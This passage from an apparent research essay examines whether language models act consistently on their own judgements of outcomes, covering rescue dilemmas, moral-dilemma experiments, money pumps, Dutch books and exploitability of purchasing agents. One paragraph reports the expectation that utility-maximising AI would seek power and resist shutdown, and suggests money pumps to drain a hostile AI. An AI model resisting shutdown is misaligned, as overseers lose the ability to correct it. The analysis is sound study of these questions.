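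The researchers suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly work harder for one country. It is less reassuring if someone asks a model to divide relief money between countries, because that task resembles the forced choices that revealed the preferences. The researchers also didn't test the most capable models.

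### The girl and the camera

A model's choice of action can also conflict with its judgement of the consequences. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that must choose whether to deal first with a healthy girl playing in ankle-deep seawater or a professional camera lying underwater nearby. The other stays in the sea for another 30 seconds. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the girl because "human safety takes priority over equipment", although she was in little danger and the water was damaging the camera.

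The researchers wrote 285 prompts of this kind, based on 34 physical situations, 26 of them involving animals. Nine models answered each prompt four times, with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. Claude Sonnet 5 put the person or animal first in 7 per cent of its answers, GPT-5.6 Sol in 31 per cent, and Jev 1.13, which outputs a choice instead of text, in 79 per cent. Four human raters never put the person or animal first, but this is partly because the researchers had screened the situations, in part by whether other people preferred to deal with the object first.

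Two smaller sets of prompts tested whether the models could compare the risks. Every model chose the fragile object at least 85 per cent of the time when a sturdy object replaced the living thing, and chose the living thing at least 85 per cent of the time when it was in greater danger. So the models can usually respond to physical consequences, including when a life is at stake.

Li and colleagues then picked eight situations in which models often put the person or animal first. They asked each model about the two risks separately before asking it to choose. The table shows how often a model still put the person or animal first after correctly stating that the person or animal faced the smaller risk.

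| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.0% | 6.8% |
| dots3-note-prev | 9.3% | 12.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 15.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.6% | 57.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.9% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.7% | 10.7% |

Jev mostly failed differently, by misjudging the risk to the object. When it judged that risk correctly, it chose the object in 23 of 25 conversations. Stating the risks first may have been enough to correct most of GPT-5.6 Sol's choices, but the experiment has no matching conversations without the risk questions for comparison. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning shows the clearest gap between judgement and action. It compared the risks correctly in all 64 conversations but put the living thing first in 37 of them.

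This need not be a mistake, though it resembles the contradictions between stated probabilities and actions in small models. If a model values a child's life at $10 million and the camera at $2,000, it should choose the girl whenever the 30 seconds raise her chance of dying by more than 1 in 5,000, and a "low risk" could still be higher than that. Li and colleagues don't claim that saving the camera first is morally right. The same defence is harder to make for another of their examples, in which a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water next to an e-book reader.

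To find out what drives these choices, Li and colleagues edited the models' written reasoning and had the models continue from the edited text. Adding a sentence that living things should come before property raised the share of choices for the living thing by 19 to 38 percentage points in four models. Adding a reminder that the object was in more danger shifted choices towards the object by at most 5 points.

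That comparison favours the rule, because the added sentence almost determines the answer, while the reminder may repeat a comparison the model had already made. A better test is to remove such a rule where a model wrote it unprompted. Doing so lowered the share by 10 to 15 points in three Qwen models, so the rule has some influence on the choice.

The rule a model states is probably not the whole cause of its choice. Two small Qwen models put the living thing first about as often before their developer trained them to answer questions as they did afterwards, but their explanations changed. In the smaller model, general rules rose from 33 to 79 per cent of explanations, while invented dangers fell from 39 to 15 per cent. If the stated rule were the main cause, that model should also have protected the living thing more often after training.

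### Adding consequences to a dilemma

A more direct way to test whether outcomes matter is to ask models about a dilemma with and without stating its consequences. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) did this with 14 models and up to 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a colleague who is also a friend bullying students. The version with consequences adds that if the teacher stays silent, the bullying gets worse and the teacher loses their job, and if the teacher reports it, the friendship ends.

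Most decisions were the same in both versions, with agreement ranging from 73 per cent for Qwen3 VL 8B to 97 per cent for GPT-OSS 20B. This range excludes one model that gave usable answers to both versions of only nine dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision in 16 of 100 dilemmas. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that most of the information behind a decision comes from the text of the dilemma.

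A model can have high agreement and still take consequences into account. It is easy to guess that bullying may continue if nobody reports it, so a model that had already considered this has little reason to change its answer. Each option also gained a bad consequence, and the two may cancel out. The changes that did occur are equally hard to interpret, because the comparison didn't include a version with irrelevant sentences of the same length. There is also no agreed answer to measure the models against, because any two of the three human annotators still disagreed on about a third of the dilemmas after reading the consequences.

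An older experiment, *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024), gave 20 models 1,730 dilemmas between two values, such as truth and loyalty. It then added a bad consequence to the action a model had chosen and a good one to the alternative. GPT-4o switched to the alternative in only 5.6 per cent of dilemmas. Four others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, switched in 9 to 10 per cent, while two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, switched in 21.0 and 31.9 per cent.

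Yuan and colleagues infer that larger models lean towards deontology, the view that some actions are right or wrong whatever their consequences. Their other findings partly support this. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely changed their choice because of a consequence, but when the prompt said that the other value was more important, GPT-4o switched in 71.0 per cent of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 83.1 per cent.

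Some of the switches may have nothing to do with consequences. Listing the two actions in the opposite order changed Llama 3 70B's choice in 8.3 per cent of dilemmas, almost as often as the unfavourable consequences did. Reordering changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choice in only 3.9 per cent, so the consequences probably did affect some of its choices.

These models are old, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In the dilemma about banning a social media user, described earlier, some models reversed their preference completely once the prompt mentioned the harm a ban would prevent. The effect of mentioning a consequence probably depends on whether the information is new to the model and on how close the decision was.

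### What would tell the explanations apart?

One explanation for these gaps is that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by the ranking, as a person can rank chess openings without wanting to play. The ranking would then affect only the model's answers to questions about outcomes. The writing contest fits this explanation, but the reported match between preferences and donation advice doesn't. A better test would give a model ten tasks, each funding a different outcome, and only enough time for five. If it chose the tasks that fund its preferred outcomes, the ranking would be guiding its actions, even if it did every task equally well. If its choices were unrelated to the ranking, the ranking would seem to affect only how it answers questions.

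Models may instead follow rules. This fits the example of the girl and the camera, and GPT-4o's readiness to switch values when told to. Following a rule is hard to distinguish from ranking outcomes in an extreme way, because someone who thinks any risk to a child is worse than any damage to property will make the same choices as someone who follows the rule "people first". But if the girl is sitting safely on the beach beside her parents, going to her first prevents no harm. A model that chooses by outcomes should then rescue the camera, and one that still goes to the girl is following the rule.

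Researchers could also raise the value of the object, replacing the camera with a hard drive that holds a family's only photographs, then with one that holds a town's land records. A model that weighs outcomes against each other should switch at some point, and where it switches would show how it values them. If a model never switches, it is either following a rule or giving the child absolute priority, and the version on the beach could show which.

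The remaining explanation is that the models don't believe the promised outcome will happen. A sponsor who funds a thousand rescues because of one good essay is implausible, and a model that doesn't believe the offer has no reason to work harder for it, however strongly it prefers the outcome. Researchers could test this by running two versions of a contest with the same modest outcomes. In one, they would actually fund the outcomes and let the model check records of earlier payments. In the other, they would tell the model that the contest is imaginary. If preferred outcomes improved the work only when the payments were real, the null result in the writing contest would be weak evidence about the models' motives.

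Before a model decides what to do in a dilemma, researchers could ask it how likely each added consequence is. If it puts the chance that the teacher will lose the job at 5 per cent, it has a good reason not to change its answer. If it puts the chance at 90 per cent, rates the job loss as worse than the end of the friendship, and still chooses to stay silent, it is not acting on its own judgement of the outcomes.

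## Does choosing well among actions require coherent combination?

There is an argument that a model will choose badly if it acts on its own judgements of outcomes and those judgements are inconsistent. Most actions have several consequences, so an agent has to weigh them against one another. If it weighs them differently from one choice to the next, some of its choices will undo what others achieved, and it won't reliably serve any aim.

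An agent can sometimes choose well without combining consequences coherently. It doesn't need to weigh them when one action is better in every respect, and it may never face both of two choices that would conflict. Philosophers have therefore looked for situations in which inconsistent preferences guarantee a loss.

### Paying to go in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). An associate professorship (B) would pay $5,500 and an assistant professorship (C) $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because the $1,000 difference in salary is a lot of money.

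The dean knows this, so he offers her swaps at $20 each. She trades A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call this scheme a money pump.

It works only if her preferences are strict, since someone indifferent between two contracts has no reason to pay to swap them. Each preference must also be worth $20 to her, although a dean who charged one cent could exploit much weaker ones. Her preferences must stay the same throughout the meeting, and she must treat each offer as if it were the last.

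If she knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the third, so accepting the second would bring her back to A, $60 poorer. She prefers having C for $20, so she declines the second offer and pays only once.

Gustafsson describes another scheme that works even on someone with foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to end the negotiation and let her keep A. If she declines, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if she declines that too, a free swap of A for C. She knows she would accept C at the end. Declining B would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Declining to pay would therefore get her B, and she prefers A to B even if keeping A costs her $20. So she pays $20 for a contract she could have kept for nothing by declining all three offers.

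Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that reasoning backwards usually requires assuming that an agent will act rationally even after she has made an irrational choice. The dean's second scheme needs a weaker assumption, because paying ends the negotiation at once.

### Ways out of the pump

She could decide in advance to decline every offer and keep to her plan. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, agrees that nobody can exploit such a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. Gustafsson rejects resoluteness as an answer. If she still prefers C when the last offer comes, declining it means acting against her own preference, which he considers irrational. If making the plan changed her preferences, she avoided exploitation by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests that they were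 the problem.

That dispute is about what makes an agent rational. A developer only needs to know whether the agent will lose money, and can program it to keep to a plan or never to pay for something it already has. The rule against paying only limits the damage. In the dean's second scheme, it would save the academic $20, but she would then accept B and leave with a contract she likes less than the one she came with.

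A more radical reply is that it isn't clear she has lost by her own standards. She has the same contract and $60 less, which she considers worse. But she also considered each of the three swaps an improvement worth more than $20, and it isn't obvious why one comparison should overrule the other three. This reply has some force for a person acting only for herself, but much less for an agent acting for someone else. If a shopping agent pays $60 in fees and ends up with the same flight, the customer has lost $60 by her own standards, whatever the agent prefers.

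Preferences can also be incomplete instead of cyclic. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. The agent prefers neither, and still prefers neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If it were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. We can't represent this agent as maximising expected utility, because that would require giving each option a utility, and the agent would then either prefer the option with the higher utility or be indifferent between them.

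The agent might swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, but its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. The egg minus a dollar is worse than the egg, so the agent keeps the album. Thornley shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers.

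He examines the theorems that people cite to show that any agent must maximise expected utility or risk a needless loss, and finds that none of them proves this. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, links expected utility to the four axioms described earlier but does not involve losses. Money-pump arguments do involve losses, but they rest on assumptions that people can reject.

Thornley's policy doesn't help the academic, whose strict preferences are cyclic. It may help language models, because some of their inconsistent answers may come from missing preferences, which a forced choice can't distinguish from weak ones. To follow the policy, an agent would only need a record of the options it has turned down.

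### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are exploitable because of how they choose words. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. When someone asks it to choose between actions A and B, its answer depends on which word is more probable, and that word may not name the more valuable action.

He assumes that a model's answers to related questions fit together, as if they all came from one set of hypotheses with fixed probabilities. For a choice among three actions, the hypotheses are rankings:

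| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

A is above B in the first and third rankings, whose probabilities total 0.6, so the model answers "A" with probability 0.6. B is above C in the first and second rankings, and C is above A in the last three, each also with a total probability of 0.6. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Goldstein concludes that it would pay a small price for each swap and lose money.

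The example is sound, but he is wrong to claim that such cycles must appear once a model spreads its probability over enough rankings. The Thurstonian chooser described earlier draws a new utility for every outcome each time, so every ranking has some probability. But she is more likely to pick x than y exactly when x has the higher average utility, so her most probable answers follow the order of the averages and never form a cycle.

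Goldstein also infers too quickly that a model would pay for the action it tends to choose. The probability of 0.6 applies when the model must pick one of two actions, but an agent that receives an offer can usually keep what it has. If it would pick A with a probability of only 0.6, a small fee might make it decline the offer.

His argument is stronger when a model draws its answers at random, as chatbots usually do, because it can then answer one question from one ranking and the next from another. Such switching may be rare. If a model follows a single ranking 99 per cent of the time on each pair, only about 1 per cent of triples will form cycles. But a trader who can repeat an offer as often as he likes needs the model to accept only once. If it accepts a bad trade one time in a hundred, he will need a hundred attempts on average.

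Goldstein accepts that a model can avoid all this within one conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers and can stay consistent with them. That protects an agent that keeps a record, but not a company that runs a thousand copies of a purchasing agent in separate conversations. A trader could sell one swap to each of three copies, and the company would pay for all three.

He makes a parallel argument about beliefs. Suppose a model is unsure about a race that Red and Blue can't both win, and divides its probability among three hypotheses:

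| | Red wins | Blue wins | Red or Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (probability 0.4) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis (probability 0.3) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis (probability 0.3) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most probable answers are inconsistent with each other. If the model bets at these odds, it will pay $30 for a ticket that returns $100 if Red wins and $40 for a similar ticket on Blue, and it will sell a $100 ticket on "Red or Blue" for $30. It is then $40 down before the race. If either horse wins, it collects $100 and pays out $100. If neither wins, no more money changes hands. Philosophers call a set of bets like this, which loses money whatever happens, a Dutch book.

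The weighted averages do add up, and Goldstein notes that a person unsure about the chances would use them. An external program could make a model do the same by prompting it with the question many times and averaging the answers.

Language models can be exploited in practice. Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) found models directly vulnerable to both Dutch books and money pumps.

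### Coherence as a basis for trust

Ajayi and colleagues want coherence for a different reason. They argue that to trust an agent, you need some idea of how it will act in a new situation, given how it has acted in others. You can't form such an idea if its values in one choice are unrelated to its values in the next, even if each choice looks reasonable. They think coherence is probably necessary for an agent to act safely in situations unlike those in its training.

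An incoherent agent can be perfectly predictable in a narrow job. A customer who always takes tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea has cyclic preferences, but a waiter who has served him a few times can predict which of any two he will order. The waiter will be unable to predict the order only when all three drinks are on the menu. The example supports Ajayi and colleagues only for new situations.

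Their results are mixed. They predicted held-out choices from an outcome's position on its ladder and the rival it faced, with an average AUC of 91.8 per cent, compared with 66.4 per cent when they shuffled the positions. The choices were therefore quite predictable, although about two fifths of the curves fell at some point. But models with more curves that never fell also had more predictable choices, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 16 configurations.

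Part of that correlation may come from flat curves, which never fall and are very easy to predict. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had a notably flat average curve and an AUC of 96.1 per cent. You could predict its choices without learning whether improving an outcome affected them.

### When does an error change the choice?

Most decisions don't involve a scheming dean or a bookmaker. In those decisions, the harm from a faulty way of combining consequences depends on how often it leads to a different action and how much worse that action is.

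The council's closure had values of +9 and −5, and its trees and benches +3 and +2. Suppose a model adds these values but counts the most extreme one in each plan one and a half times:

| Plan | Simple sum | Sum with extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, with lost trade at −5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Closure, with lost trade at −2 | 7 | 11.5 |
| Trees and benches | 5 | 6.5 |

The extra weight reverses the choice when lost trade is −5. The error does no harm at −2, because both methods then choose the closure.

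To see when a reversal happens, let S₁ and S₂ be the sums for the two plans, E₁ and E₂ their most extreme values, and k the extra weight, which is 0.5 here. The model's scores differ by

(S₁ − S₂) + k(E₁ − E₂)

For the original plans, the difference is −1 + 6k, which is positive when k is above 1/6, so an extra weight of only 17 per cent is enough to change the decision. If lost trade is −2, the difference is 2 + 6k, which is positive for any extra weight.

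The same reasoning covers other kinds of error. If a model's total for each action is wrong by at most d, it can pick the worse action only when the true totals are within 2d of each other, and the mistake then loses at most 2d. The council's mistake loses one point, the difference between 5 and 4, even though the model overrated the closure by 4.5. Faulty combination is therefore most likely to change a single choice when the options are close, which is also when it is least likely to do much damage. The extra weight on extreme acts that Zhang and colleagues measured was of this kind, since it could decide only close comparisons.

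The weights don't matter when one plan is at least as good as another on every consequence and better on one, because any rule that counts each improvement in a plan's favour will choose the better plan. Averaging doesn't always count an improvement in a plan's favour. For example, a council that averaged would turn down the drinking fountain even if it were free.

Small losses matter more when an agent makes the same kind of choice many times, because they add up and no wrong choice brings a gain to offset them. An agent that loses two cents on each of a million purchases loses $20,000.

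Other people can also make close choices more common. If sellers learn that shopping agents give extra weight to a product's most extreme feature, they can add one extreme feature and spend less on the rest. The agents would then buy worse products even without cyclic preferences, and this is probably a more realistic danger than a money pump.

### Simple rules

The psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that incoherence harms people, or that people fail to learn to avoid the harm where it exists. *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?*, a summary of their work, gives the example of a patient who reacts differently to a 90 per cent success rate than to a 10 per cent failure rate. The two figures are equivalent, but the patient's reaction can be sensible because a doctor who mentions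 failure may be hinting that there is reason to worry.

The point about learning applies less well to language models. Someone who keeps losing money through a bad habit usually notices, but a deployed model will repeat its mistake unless it keeps notes, someone retrains it, or its developer corrects for the mistake in some other way.

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied men's real decisions about whether to take a PSA test, which screens for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs about probabilities led to economic loss. But the men's beliefs about the advantages and disadvantages of testing didn't explain their decisions. Inconsistent beliefs can't make a decision worse if they don't affect it, so we can infer little from this result about an agent that calculates from its beliefs.

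Some good rules are themselves incoherent. *Accuracy and Coherence* discusses a car buyer who chooses by price first and safety second, but ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of one star. Many researchers think this is better than always buying the cheapest car, because the buyer will pay slightly more for a much safer one. But it can produce a cycle, as with these three cars:

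| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| First | $18,000 | 1 star |
| Second | $18,800 | 3 stars |
| Third | $19,600 | 5 stars |

The buyer prefers the second car to the first and the third to the second, because each is two stars safer for only $800 more. But he prefers the first to the third, because it is $1,600 cheaper. His rule works well if he sees two cars and buys one. It doesn't identify a best car if he sees all three, and a dealer could exploit him if he trades cars all year.

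Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, adds that Leonard Savage limited his axioms for expected utility theory to "small worlds", in which the chooser knows every possible future state and its consequences. The dean's office is a small world, because the academic knows every offer in advance. A council that closes a street can't list everything that might follow, so it may do better with a rule that needs less information.

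Other simple rules are coherent but crude. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that adding up a few relevant factors often predicts better than expert intuition, even when every factor has the same weight. A council could apply this idea by counting each benefit as +1 and each cost as −1. The closure would then score 0, and the trees and benches would score 2. If lost trade were only −2, the closure would be better by two points, but the council would still choose the trees and benches under this rule.

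Dawes's argument suggests that the weights needn't be exact. It doesn't show that coherence is unnecessary, because equal weights always give a ranking without cycles. If inexact weights are enough, that would help models like those Ford and colleagues tested, which contradicted themselves far more often about how much better one offer was than about which was better.

### Limits and questions

A constraint rules out an action because of one consequence, however good the others are. An agent might refuse to spend more than $500, or to delete a file that has no backup. To follow such a rule, it needs to judge only that one consequence reliably. If the council rejects any plan that harms trade by more than four points, it will reject the original closure no matter how much weight it gives to clean air.

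Constraints are harder to apply to risks. Nearly every action has some chance of going badly wrong, so an agent that accepted no risk would do almost nothing. Suppose an agent accepts any action with less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying a database. If it takes a hundred such actions, each with an independent risk of 0.9 per cent, it has about a 60 per cent chance of destroying the database. A limit on the total risk would prevent this, but the agent would have to combine probabilities to apply it. Constraints also don't settle which permitted action is best, or what to do if every action breaks one.

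An agent that is unsure how much a consequence matters can also ask, but this is worth doing only if the answer could change the choice. Suppose the council knows the value of every consequence except the lost trade, and the closure is better if that loss is smaller than four points. If shopkeepers' estimates range from one to three points, the council can go ahead without asking further, but if they range from two to five, it should find out more. Asking reduces the need for exact combination but doesn't remove it, because the agent still needs to know roughly where the choice would change.

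### Letting a program combine the parts

Developers can have a language model judge the parts of a decision and use an ordinary program to combine its judgments. In DeLLMa (2024), an early example, the model estimated how likely various states of the world were and compared possible outcomes. The method then picked the action with the highest expected utility.

A program applies the same rule every time, which would remove some errors completely. A few lines of code that compare the stated probability with the threshold would stop the small models that often acted against their own probabilities from doing so, without any training.

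More recent work uses related methods. Andrews mentions that Chadwick and colleagues corrected models' incoherent answers afterwards, and that Alur and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting system in which a supervisor agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event. That supervisor is itself a model, so the system lacks the guarantee that a fixed formula provides.

A program can't correct errors in the judgements it receives. The small models' stated probabilities shifted when a prompt mentioned a decision, and a program would calculate from the shifted number. The human ratings that Pan and colleagues analysed show the same limit. A rule applied without error often picked the wrong winner when it used other people's judgements of the criteria.

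Programs can also create errors that a model might have avoided. If a program adds up a model's prices for many small improvements, the total can be far from the model's price for all of them together. If the benefits overlap, adding them counts the overlap twice. Someone also has to choose the program's rule, such as whether to add the values or use only the best or worst one.

### Coherent and wrong

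Combining consequences perfectly wouldn't guarantee good choices. If a model gave every consequence the opposite of its true value, so that clean air counted as −9 and lost trade as +5, it could add the values without error and have preferences that never form a cycle, but it would always pick the worst plan. More generally, Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility with beliefs and utilities that "could be terrible".

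Coherence can make a model with bad values behave worse, because the effects of inconsistent choices may partly cancel out. Thornley notes that people who expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility often also expect it to seek power and resist shutdown. Goldstein suggests that people might control a hostile AI by using a money pump to drain its resources. This would require the AI to keep accepting the trades, and he recognises that it could avoid them within a single long conversation.

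More coherent models may still usually choose better. The closest evidence comes from forecasting. Andrews, Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' forecasts of logically related events agreed with one another, and found that consistency predicted accuracy. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models on how forecast events turned out, which also made the models more consistent on the same checks, although that wasn't the aim.

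These findings may show only that accuracy produces coherence. True probabilities can't contradict each other, so a forecaster who gets closer to them will tend to become more consistent. But a forecaster can be coherent without being accurate. For example, someone who knows nothing about the ten horses in a race can give each a 10 per cent chance of winning, and those probabilities are coherent.

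Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a model that follows Bayes' theorem, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. This is better evidence that learning a coherent method can help. However, the training examples also contained good answers, so the benefit may not come from coherence alone.

None of these experiments measures whether coherence leads to better actions. Comparing different models wouldn't settle this, because a more capable model may be both more coherent and better at the task. Researchers could train one of two copies of a model for coherence, then have both run a simulated shop. The training that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues used would suit this test, because it teaches a model to act on its own beliefs without showing it what happened. If the trained copy earned more, its improved coherence would be a likely cause.
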